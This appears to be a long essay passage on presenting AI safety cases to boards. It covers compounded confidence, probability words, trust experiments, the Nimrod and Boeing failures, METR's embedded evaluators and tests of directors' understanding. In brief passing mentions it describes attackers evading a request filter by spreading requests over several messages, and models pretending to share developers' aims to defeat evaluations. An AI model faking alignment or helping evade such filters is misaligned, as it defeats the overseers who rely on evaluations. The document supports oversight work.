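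If the parts are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the confidence in the conclusion is the product of the seven confidences. To reach 95% overall, each part needs about 99.3%, because 0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is about 0.95. Longer arguments need even more:

| Confidence in each part | Overall, 7 parts | Overall, 30 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 4% |
| 95% | 70% | 21% |
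| 99% | 93% | 74% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 81% |

Barrett, Fox and colleagues also tried illustrative values between 60% and 90% for the seven parts, which gave an overall confidence of about 17%. A more pessimistic method, which subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%, gave zero.

They advise against treating such figures as absolute values because many of the inputs are expert judgements, often about future events. The parts are also unlikely to be independent, since the same team and budget may support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown. Multiplying the parts gives them all equal importance and leaves out any second line of argument that could support the same claim. It also lowers the calculated confidence when a team spells out a hidden assumption, because that adds another part to the argument, even though the case has become clearer.

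The numbers are more useful for comparing doubts. In the example, resolving the doubt about whether monitors would notice an attack raises the overall figure from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about whether managers would switch the model off raises it only to 20%. A safety team could use the comparison to decide which doubt to investigate first, and a board could ask to see it.

The 17% confidence is a rough estimate of how likely the argument is to hold, so it belongs in the formula as P(sound). A director should also not read it as an 83% chance of disaster. If she is 95% confident in each of seven parts, her overall confidence is 70%. With the same risks as before, 0.1% if the argument is sound and 2% if it isn't, the overall risk would be about 0.67%, while the summary's headline would still be 0.1%.

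### Probability words

Many organisations express probabilities in words because an exact figure may look more precise than the evidence allows. Some publish scales that define these words so that they are used consistently. The table compares the scales used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), NATO and US intelligence agencies. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* presents the first three together.

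| Scale | "Likely" | "Very likely" |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 66–100% | 90–100% |
| EFSA | 66–90% | 90–95% |
| NATO | 60–90% | Above 90% ("highly likely") |
| US intelligence | 55–80% | 80–95% |

The scales also differ on "very unlikely", which means less than 10% to the IPCC but 5% to 20% in US intelligence reports. A director who read the phrase in Anthropic's Risk Report could reach quite different conclusions depending on which scale she had in mind.

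Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers use it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to put numbers on the probability words in sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. Their answers differed significantly from the official meanings even when they had the scale. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues ran a similar test on 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016) reports that people in every sample read the words as much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, his employer, says the vast majority read "very likely" in one sentence as around 70%, when the IPCC meant more than 90%.

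Some of this pull towards the middle may reflect careless answers, because someone who misjudges a probability of 98% can guess far too low but at most two points too high. If directors respond in the same way, they will find "harm is very unlikely" more worrying than the safety team intended, and "the filter very likely works" less reassuring. Both errors favour caution, but they would make even safe systems look riskier.

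Verbal probability scales are also too coarse at the low end for severe AI risks. The lowest term on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. It applies to both a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and a one-in-ten-million chance, a difference that could decide whether a board approves a release.

The simplest remedy is to put the number next to the word. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Participants read sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors could have meant. One group saw the official range in brackets after each phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Another could click a link to a table, a third could see the range by hovering over the phrase, and a control group saw only the words.

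The researchers measured how far each participant's range overlapped the official one. For example, someone who answered 1% to 15% for "very unlikely" would score 53%, because the two ranges together cover 19 percentage points and share 10 of them. The average overlap was 66% with brackets and 32% in the control group. The link and the mouse-over text made little difference. Readers often ignore such aids. In an earlier survey by Budescu's group, also described by Wintle and colleagues, participants opened the table only one time in eight. Bracketed numbers in that survey raised the share of answers consistent with the IPCC's meaning from 27% to 40%.

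People who had the range in front of them could have copied it, so the result shows only that they knew what the author meant. It doesn't show whether they would make better decisions. Even so, adding numbers in brackets takes almost no effort, and EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that the research consistently criticises using probability words alone.

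A company could also choose words based on what its readers already take them to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, point out that organisations' scales of probability words vary greatly and that few have been tested empirically. They developed methods for building scales from people's own interpretations of the words. A board secretary could do something similar by asking each director what percentage "unlikely" suggests. If eight directors give eight different answers, the secretary would have good reason to replace the word with a number.

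### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experiments suggest that a safety team has little reason to fear losing the board's trust by admitting how much it doesn't know, if it expresses its uncertainty as a range. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments in which a total of 5,780 people read short texts on subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India.

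In the first experiment, one text gave the number of unemployed people in the UK as an estimated 1,484,000. Some participants also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others instead read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the combined results of the four online experiments, in standard deviations.

| Change compared with no stated uncertainty | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
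|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment on the BBC News website. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to the headline rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, but did not significantly affect trust in the figure or in the statisticians who produced it.

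During the COVID-19 pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty affects trust, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). In their first study, 10,519 participants in 12 countries read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement significantly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

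A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, compared estimates of current deaths with predictions for the following week. The predictions are closer to a safety case, which makes claims about what will happen after release. Again, ranges had no significant effect on trust. The verbal statement made people trust the numbers less but did not affect their trust in the source.

Losing some trust in an uncertain number is reasonable, as van der Bles and colleagues point out. A safety team should want the board to rely less on a weak estimate but still believe that the team reports its estimates honestly. Ranges come closer to achieving this than a vague statement that "there is some uncertainty". A single hedging word may not work at all. In one of the experiments, adding "estimated" before a figure did not make it seem any less certain.

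Readers may notice a range but pay little attention to its width. In the second experiment, halving the range for some participants and doubling it for others did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. A board might therefore react to a risk of "0.05% to 0.2%" much as it would to "0.01% to 1%". The summary can help by comparing the range with something the board already knows, such as "the top of this range is five times the limit the board set in January".

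These participants were mostly reading official statistics and had nothing to decide, whereas a director is reading figures from people who want her approval and may be more suspicious from the start. The experiments also tested only direct uncertainty, so we can infer little from them about how a board would react to hearing that the evidence itself is poor.

### Warnings about weak evidence

Readers respond when told that evidence is weak. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Those who read that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information 0.25 standard deviations less than those who saw no rating, and thought eye protection was less effective by 0.19 standard deviations.

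People who saw no rating were more trusting, so they evidently had not assumed that the evidence was poor. A company that doesn't state the quality of its evidence will probably benefit. The lower ratings for effectiveness also suggest that a warning about the evidence may make readers revise their view of what the evidence is about. This would encourage caution when the evidence for a safeguard is weak, but it might also lead readers to conclude that a danger is small because the evidence for it is weak.

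A warning can also make people warier without helping them decide what to do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard disclaimer against detailed messages about the risks of asking chatbots for health information, in an experiment with 500 people. The detailed messages lowered trust in chatbots by 0.45 standard deviations, and messages specifically about health lowered it further. But on average, people did not become more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. After the detailed messages, people who knew more about AI reported more confidence, while those who disliked analytical thinking reported less.

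The people who saw the detailed messages also had to rate them and write down their thoughts, so some of the effect may come from the extra time they spent on the subject. Feeling confident about a decision is also different from making a good one. Still, a board that reads a long list of AI risks could easily become uneasy without knowing whether to refuse, delay or add a safeguard, so a warning is more useful if it includes the action that would address the risk.

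The main experiment by Warren and colleagues, with 5,151 people, tested several ways of displaying a chatbot's confidence or its sources. The displays slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. A board votes before anyone can know whether the safety case was right, so initial impressions may matter more for a board than they did in the experiment.

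### A confidence diagram and medicine's GRADE ratings

Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend giving executives a diagram that shows evidence quality, argument quality, scientific agreement and a figure for overall confidence. A short text would explain the diagram, and a reviewer's signed judgement could accompany it. They define high scientific agreement as agreement among organisations with different incentives, including regulators or other outsiders who have thoroughly reviewed the case. They expect the low confidence figure in their example to prompt questions from the decision-maker.

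Many groups that write clinical guidelines use a simpler system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Raters usually start evidence from randomised trials at "high" and evidence from observational studies at "low". They then lower the rating for problems such as bias, conflicting results, or studies of patients who differ from those the guideline covers. They report the size of the treatment's effect separately, so a doctor can see when a drug's large estimated benefit is based on weak evidence.

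| | Confidence diagram | GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Evidence, argument, scientific agreement and overall confidence | Certainty of the evidence for each outcome |
| Result | Four separate ratings | One of four levels |
| Rules for choosing a rating | Mostly undefined | Published criteria, applied by judgement |

GRADE's published criteria are a considerable advantage because two reviewers who disagree can use them to find out why. Some of these criteria would carry over to AI quite easily. For example, hacking exercises on practice networks would get a lower rating because they differ from attacks on real ones. But a safety case would need more than a rating of its evidence. A medical trial often measures the outcome that patients care about, whereas an AI developer needs a long argument to connect a test score to the risk of a real attack. The diagram's separate rating for the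 argument is therefore worth keeping.

It also helps to report how much experts agree separately from how confident they are. When Barack Obama was deciding whether to order the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, some intelligence officers put the chance that bin Laden was there at 30% or 40%, and others at 80% or 90%. Obama told the meeting that it was basically 50–50. Someone who received only that figure would not know how much the officers disagreed, and could not ask what the more confident ones had seen that the others hadn't.

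The diagram's main danger is that readers will average the four ratings. Excellent evidence is of little use if the argument linking it to the conclusion fails, yet three good ratings and one bad one may look like a fairly strong case. The ratings also overlap, because the confidence figure presumably depends on the evidence and the argument. A director who counts each rating separately may give the same strength or weakness too much weight.

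The diagram has not yet been tested on executives. A trial should include some cases with one fatal weakness and check whether readers notice it. It should also compare the diagram with a plain table of the same four ratings, because tables performed much better when people had to find security risks.

### A model statement

A short text can keep these matters apart without a diagram. For the invented model, a safety team might write:

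> We put the chance that someone uses version 2.1 in a serious attack on an industrial control system before 30 September at about 0.5%, or one in 200. The risk is about 0.1% if our argument is sound and 2% if it is not, and we think there is a one-in-five chance that it is not. The quality of the evidence is low because our own staff ran one test, in English only, and nobody has repeated it. New tests could easily change our estimate. Our main concern is that attackers might get past the filter by spreading a request over several messages. We have not tested this, but the 0.5% already allows for it. In May, an outside team will send the system 400 requests of this kind. If the system answers more than 40, we will change our conclusion and advise the board to withdraw the model.

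The first line gives the overall risk before the more reassuring 0.1%, because a hurried reader may remember only one number. The third line makes clear that the estimate already includes the main doubt, so that a careful director doesn't raise the estimate again to account for it. The last line commits the company to a response before anyone knows the result, which makes it harder to explain away bad news in June. It is also the only line that gives the board a choice, since the directors could postpone the release until the outside team has finished.

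These figures are invented, and a real team would have to explain where its own came from. If its experts cannot agree on even a rough likelihood, it should write "our experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 5%" and give the main reason they differ. If they cannot produce an estimate, the team should say so in the summary rather than write "low", which would suggest that somebody had made one.

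## Relying on experts and checking what the overseer understands

The invented safety team put the overall risk of its model at about 0.5%, and most of that comes from a one-in-five chance that its own argument is wrong. A director can't check the one-in-five figure herself, so she has to decide how far to trust the team, as she does for most of what she reads in a safety case summary.

A director's reliance on experts is warranted deference if she can state and defend her reasons for it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track record. A director will struggle to assess the arguments, and agreement is weak evidence if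 the experts all relied on the same test. But she can look into their interests and track records much as she would when hiring a finance chief.

### What a director can check without technical skill

A director can judge a reviewer's independence by asking who chose the reviewer, who pays them and who can end the arrangement. The answers are often mixed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a large amount of free access to the companies' models. This access is a much weaker tie than a fee, though METR's work would be harder without it.

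She can also ask what the reviewer saw and did, since someone who only read the company's report adds little to it. A favourable review is also weaker evidence if the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

The value of a reviewer's approval depends on how often that reviewer objects to flawed arguments and to sound ones. Suppose a director thinks there is a 20% chance that a safety argument has a serious flaw, and the reviewer objects to 70% of seriously flawed arguments and 10% of sound ones. If the reviewer approves the argument, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one-third, so the chance of a flaw falls to about 8%. With the invented team's other figures, the overall risk would fall from about 0.5% to about 0.25%. If the reviewer approves every argument, approval changes neither number.

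| Flawed arguments the reviewer objects to | Chance of a flaw after approval | Chance of a flaw after an objection |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8% | 64% |
| 20% | 18% | 33% |
| 10% (no better than chance) | 20% | 20% |

Nobody will have exact figures like these for a real reviewer, but a director can ask when the reviewer last objected to something and whether the company changed its plans as a result. If the reviewer has never objected, the company's work may always have been excellent, but the director shouldn't assume so.

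Finally, the overseer can ask where the experts disagreed. A summary that reports only their final agreed view leaves out earlier objections, and a specialist's strongest objection is often easier to understand than the full argument.

These checks mostly assess a reviewer's honesty and effort, and an honest, hard-working reviewer can still be bad at the job. In October 2026, Anthropic listed expertise among its requirements for outside evaluators, along with independence, access and freedom to publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), this expertise includes the ability to notice when an evaluation has failed, for instance because a model is pretending to share its developers' aims. A lay director can't test for that skill herself, so she would have to ask another specialist about the reviewer's past work.

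### The Nimrod handover

The loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 shows that deference can go badly wrong even when an independent adviser is involved. The British military had required safety cases for its aircraft since September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

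When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left 40% of the hazards "open", or unresolved, and 30% "unclassified", according to the inquiry's executive summary, which a training company has republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlapped, so the percentages can't be added together. Hazard H73, the danger of fire from a hot-air duct close to the fuel, was in both.

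At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work properly. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. He later recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The customer could have discovered the problem without any knowledge of aircraft by checking BAE Systems' own reports for the number of hazards still open. But the ministry's team had given the project to a relatively junior person with too little supervision, and it did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone who was poorly briefed to the crucial meeting, then signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Its approval was therefore worthless as evidence, but the ministry's team probably saw it as independent confirmation.

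The ministry's team then had to formally judge whether to accept the remaining risks, a step British safety engineers call "sentencing". It rated H73 "tolerable". A similar duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a warning. But the aircraft had flown for thirty years, which made it easy to assume it was safe.

The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod could have given a useful second opinion on its safety case. They had no part in writing it, and Haddon-Cave found that very few of them even knew it existed. At an AI company, the staff who test a model and monitor its use could give the board a similar second opinion.

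The inquiry criticised ten people by name, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. In a statement responding to the inquiry, BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in its own procedures. The disaster shows that a customer, a contractor and an adviser can all approve a safety case while almost half of its hazards remain unresolved. We can't infer from it how often advisers sign what they haven't read, because it is a single event, reconstructed by people who knew how it ended.

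### What Boeing's board did not ask for

The Nimrod's overseers did not properly read the reports they received. Shareholders who sued Boeing's directors said the board had no regular arrangement for receiving safety reports.

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both cases, software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing's shareholders argued that its directors had failed in their duty to oversee the company.

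The directors asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to dismiss the case, but in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed most of the claims against them to proceed. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she concluded that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had set up no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and had ignored warning signs between the two crashes. At this stage of a case, a court assumes that the alleged facts are true. The parties agreed to settle in November 2021, so the allegations never went to trial.

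According to the allegations described in the judge's opinion, no committee of Boeing's board was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not discuss it regularly. Managers had no standing duty to report on safety. They told the directors about it occasionally, but mostly passed on favourable news or information about business strategy. Employees had raised concerns internally, but the board had no system for hearing about them.

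After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's directors allegedly accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and treated the crash largely as a threat to the company's reputation. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, they decided to postpone an internal investigation while regulators completed theirs.

None of the missing steps required engineering skill. A director doesn't need to understand flight software to ask for a safety report every quarter, or to ask what would happen if the sensor failed. The answer about the sensor might have been misleading, and nobody can know whether better questions would have prevented the second crash.

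The case is most relevant to AI companies such as OpenAI, where the board's safety committee can demand reports but has no guarantee of receiving one before each release. That power protects people only if directors use it, and the simplest way to ensure they do is to schedule the request before there is any reason for concern.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Outside reviewers have usually seen only what an AI company chose to send them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to what its own risk assessment staff have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

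The arrangement is the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing for its evaluators.

| Level | Example | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

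Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Such a statement is particularly useful to lay readers, who can understand an evaluator's complaint about a redaction they couldn't judge themselves.

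A director should therefore read reviews from the two named organisations differently. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing its review, so a favourable one should count for less. Serious criticism published under those terms would be strong evidence of a problem, and also a good sign that Anthropic is willing to hear about problems. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

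METR still can't see customer data, legally protected communications or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its model designs because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it aims to share such details when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six evaluators have learned, which protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues who could spot a mistake.

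Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank can't send her away, whereas METR is there by agreement. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic had become more open in recent talks, according to one person familiar with them.

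The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed terms that any developer could adopt: private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. An overseer at another company could use this list to decide how much to rely on an outside review.

A reviewer can also help readers who can't see the evidence by publishing how its assessment changed. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the dangers of AI systems that automate research and development. It released its original review alongside an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make to the report, with an appendix on how the two differed. A director who compares them can see what METR first objected to, which a single final verdict would not have shown.

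In the later version, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers try to mark each place where a conclusion depends on evidence the public can't see. They list material they used from an earlier review of an Anthropic report, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This lets readers tell roughly how much they are relying on METR's word.

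The title also gives the review's scope, which a board paper could easily leave out by reporting that "METR reviewed the Risk Report". METR's review covered the section on automated research and offered no assurance about the lapsed biological weapons filters.

### Testing the overseer's own understanding

Even with an excellent reviewer, a director has to understand enough to know what she is relying on the reviewer for. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues devised a method for checking this understanding and tested it mainly on their RobotCorp example. They worry that a polished safety case no longer proves that anyone understands it, because companies work under time pressure and language models can now write coherent documents that nobody has thought through.

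The method begins with an existing safety case, a specific decision and a named person accountable for that decision. Specialists first extend the safety case by explaining how each claim connects to evidence, where the argument agrees or conflicts with outside knowledge, and which simplifications it relies on. A simplification can be false and still useful, so the specialists have to argue that each one is accurate enough for this decision. They also say where their own understanding is limited.

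The decision-maker then writes a "personal understanding statement". Its top-level claim is that she understands enough to make this particular decision, and she has to support that claim with evidence, much as a safety team supports a claim about a model. The statement covers four things:

- the safety argument and its evidence;
- the system and the setting in which people will use it;
- the decision, including what happens if it is wrong;
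- why she faces this decision and not an alternative, such as a smaller release.

An overseer who overlooks the last item can make a poor decision despite understanding all the others. A director might understand a model, its safety case and the consequences of release well, but never ask why the board was considering a full release when a three-month trial was possible. The RobotCorp team avoided this mistake by narrowing its decision.

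For each of the four, the decision-maker has to show that she can reason from the evidence to the claim, explain the argument in her own words, predict how it would change in new circumstances, raise plausible doubts about it, and say how it would need revising if a doubt proved correct. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that prediction will be especially important. Prediction is also harder to fake than explanation, because she can memorise an explanation but not the answer to a question she hasn't seen.

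The overseer labels each part of her understanding as direct grasp or warranted deference. Direct grasp means she could reconstruct and defend that part herself. If she defers, she must still know what role the part plays in the argument and say why she trusts whoever does understand it. A director who writes "I trust the safety team" has not met this requirement. She would come much closer by writing "I rely on the outside reviewer, who read the test records and has objected to two of our last five releases."

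She also keeps a register of what she doesn't understand, noting how much of each item she grasps and whether her decision depends on it. If it doesn't, she can leave the gap. Otherwise, she has to fill it, find good grounds for deferring to someone, or decline to decide. If she has a vague feeling that something is wrong, she records that in the statement too, as a reason to search for awkward facts that the safety case may play down. If she still has the feeling after the search, she treats it as a defeater.

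Any problem the overseer finds goes back to the specialists, who may revise the argument or the proposed decision. At the end, her understanding is judged sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient, and another person can inspect the record.

### An example for a lay director

Suppose the board has to decide whether to release version 2.1 of the invented model to the public, with its request filter on. An outside reviewer puts five questions about the safety argument to a director who has no technical background. Her answers might look like this:

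| Ability | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | What did the company test? | Staff sent 400 requests for help with attacks on industrial control systems. The system refused 388. |
| Reason | Why does that support the claim of at least 90%? | Even allowing for chance, the refusal rate is probably above 95%, but only for requests like those in the test. |
| Predict | What if a customer switches the filter off? | The claim no longer applies, because nobody tested that. |
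| Challenge | How could the claim be true and the model still be dangerous? | An attacker could spread a request over several messages. |
| Revise | What if the system answers 60 of the 400 requests in May's test? | That is above the limit of 40, so the safety team would advise us to withdraw the model. |

She doesn't need to know how the filter works to give any of these answers. Her register might then contain three entries:

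| What she doesn't fully understand | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| How the filter recognises a dangerous request | No, as long as she knows how often it works and when it is on | Records the gap and moves on |
| Whether the 400 requests resemble real attacks | Yes | Defers to the outside reviewer, a security specialist who read all 400 and has no financial tie to the company |
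| How the system handles attacks spread over several messages | Yes | Asks to postpone the release, because nobody knows and so there is nobody to defer to |

The third entry is the most valuable. Deference works only when someone has the relevant knowledge, and a director who assumes that the experts have looked into a question may be wrong.

The first entry shows a weakness in the method. The director has to know something about how the filter works to decide that she can safely ignore the rest. If it detected dangerous requests only by matching a list of English words, for example, an attacker could avoid it by writing in French, and the gap in her understanding would matter a great deal. The people who accepted the Nimrod's safety case could likewise have recorded the layout of its ducts as a detail that didn't affect their decision. Someone who understands the system and didn't write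 the safety case should therefore check the gaps a director has dismissed.

Nobody has yet taken the tests that Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote, so there is no evidence that directors who score well understand the case or make better decisions. Encouragingly, writing the test statements forced team members to admit gaps in their own understanding, even though they had worked on the safety argument.

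A chief executive may defer to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. If each of these three decisions to defer has an independent 90% chance of being well founded, there is about a 73% chance that all three are. A director can shorten the chain by speaking directly to one of the engineers.

### A signed judgement

In Assurance 2.0, the approach to safety cases that Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues build on, the evaluator also writes a "sentencing statement" saying whether they accept the case and why. In the version for decision-makers, this statement accompanies the personal understanding statement and justifies the decision.

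A signature makes it clear who is responsible, and people may read more carefully if they have to put their name to a conclusion. But the Nimrod's safety case had signatures from people who had not read the reports. A useful statement therefore has to record what the signer did as well as what she concluded. The invented director might write:

> I read the one-page summary, section 3 of the safety case and the outside reviewer's letter. I did not read the test report. I accept the claim about single-message requests, and I rely on the reviewer's opinion that the test requests were realistic. I do not accept that we know enough about attacks spread over several messages. I vote to postpone the release until the outside team reports in May.

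If something later goes wrong, an investigator can see which part the overseer misjudged. QinetiQ's representative would have found such a statement much harder to sign, because signing it would have meant admitting in the first line to having read none of the reports.

The outside challengers whom Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend can use the same format. A board learns more from a challenger's statement if it also lists the doubts the challenger raised but could not resolve.

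### Asking people to explain back what they were told

There is good evidence that people overestimate how well they understand things until they have to explain them. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how each one worked. After trying to explain the devices, people rated their understanding lower. People were much more overconfident about explanations than about simple facts. A director who correctly believes she remembers the 97% figure may therefore still be wrong to think she knows why it matters.

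Later studies suggest that this humility has limited effects on opinions. In an experiment published in 2013, explaining how a policy would work made people less sure that they understood it and more moderate about it. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiment in 2021, people again became less sure of their understanding, but their views did not become more moderate. So a director who discovers that she can't explain a safety case may still vote as she had planned.

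Doctors use a similar technique, called teach-back, in which patients repeat in their own words what they have just heard. In a study published in 2003, Dean Schillinger and colleagues recorded consultations with diabetes patients who had trouble understanding health information. Doctors checked understanding in only 12 of the 61 visits in which they introduced something new. Patients whose doctors did check were more likely to have well-controlled blood sugar, but the study was small and did not assign doctors at random, so the doctors who checked may simply have been better doctors.

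A randomised trial published by Aaron Fink and colleagues in 2010 is a better guide to how much the technique helps. It involved 575 patients who were about to agree to surgery at American veterans' hospitals. Those who had to repeat back the main points scored 71.4% on a comprehension test, compared with 68.2% for the others, which is a small but real improvement.

A patient needs to grasp a few facts about one operation, while a director has to follow an argument and notice what is missing from it. Repeating facts back would test only the "explain" part of the method, so a director who can summarise a safety case may still be unable to challenge it. The small gain in the surgical trial is a reason to expect modest results from any quick version of the method.

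### Cost and ritual

The most practical objection to all this is the time it takes. The RobotCorp exercise took twelve weeks, and the team still lacked the evidence to complete some of the analyses. No board will do that for each release. But much of the work went into the safety argument, which the company needs anyway, and the directors' part can be short. If the directors each spend three minutes writing an answer to each of five questions, they will finish in 15 minutes. The time is easier to justify for a decision that would be hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, than for a minor update.

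A more serious danger is that the tests become a formality. Haddon-Cave complained that companies wrote safety cases only to comply with the rules, and that auditors checked whether staff had followed the process without asking whether the argument was any good. The same could easily happen with personal understanding statements. A safety team that wants approval could send directors the questions with model answers attached, or a director could ask a chatbot to fill in the form. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision-makers defend the case without automated help and respond to a plausible argument that contains a deliberate error. They also want people to use the statement throughout the work on a safety case, rather than just sign it at the end.

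Directors may also be reluctant to write down what they don't understand, because the shareholders who sued Boeing's board relied heavily on the company's own records. A register of gaps could embarrass a director in court, but it could also help her by showing that she looked for problems and acted on them, which Boeing's directors allegedly failed to do. Companies would need legal advice before asking directors for candid answers.

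A director who does well may also become too confident and start overruling specialists on technical points. The "warranted deference" label should discourage this by showing her which parts she has taken on trust.

An outside reviewer could help stop the exercise from becoming a formality by writing at least one new question for each decision and reporting wrong answers to the whole board. If nobody ever gets a question wrong, and no answer ever delays or changes a release, the fifteen-minute exercise is probably a waste of the board's time.
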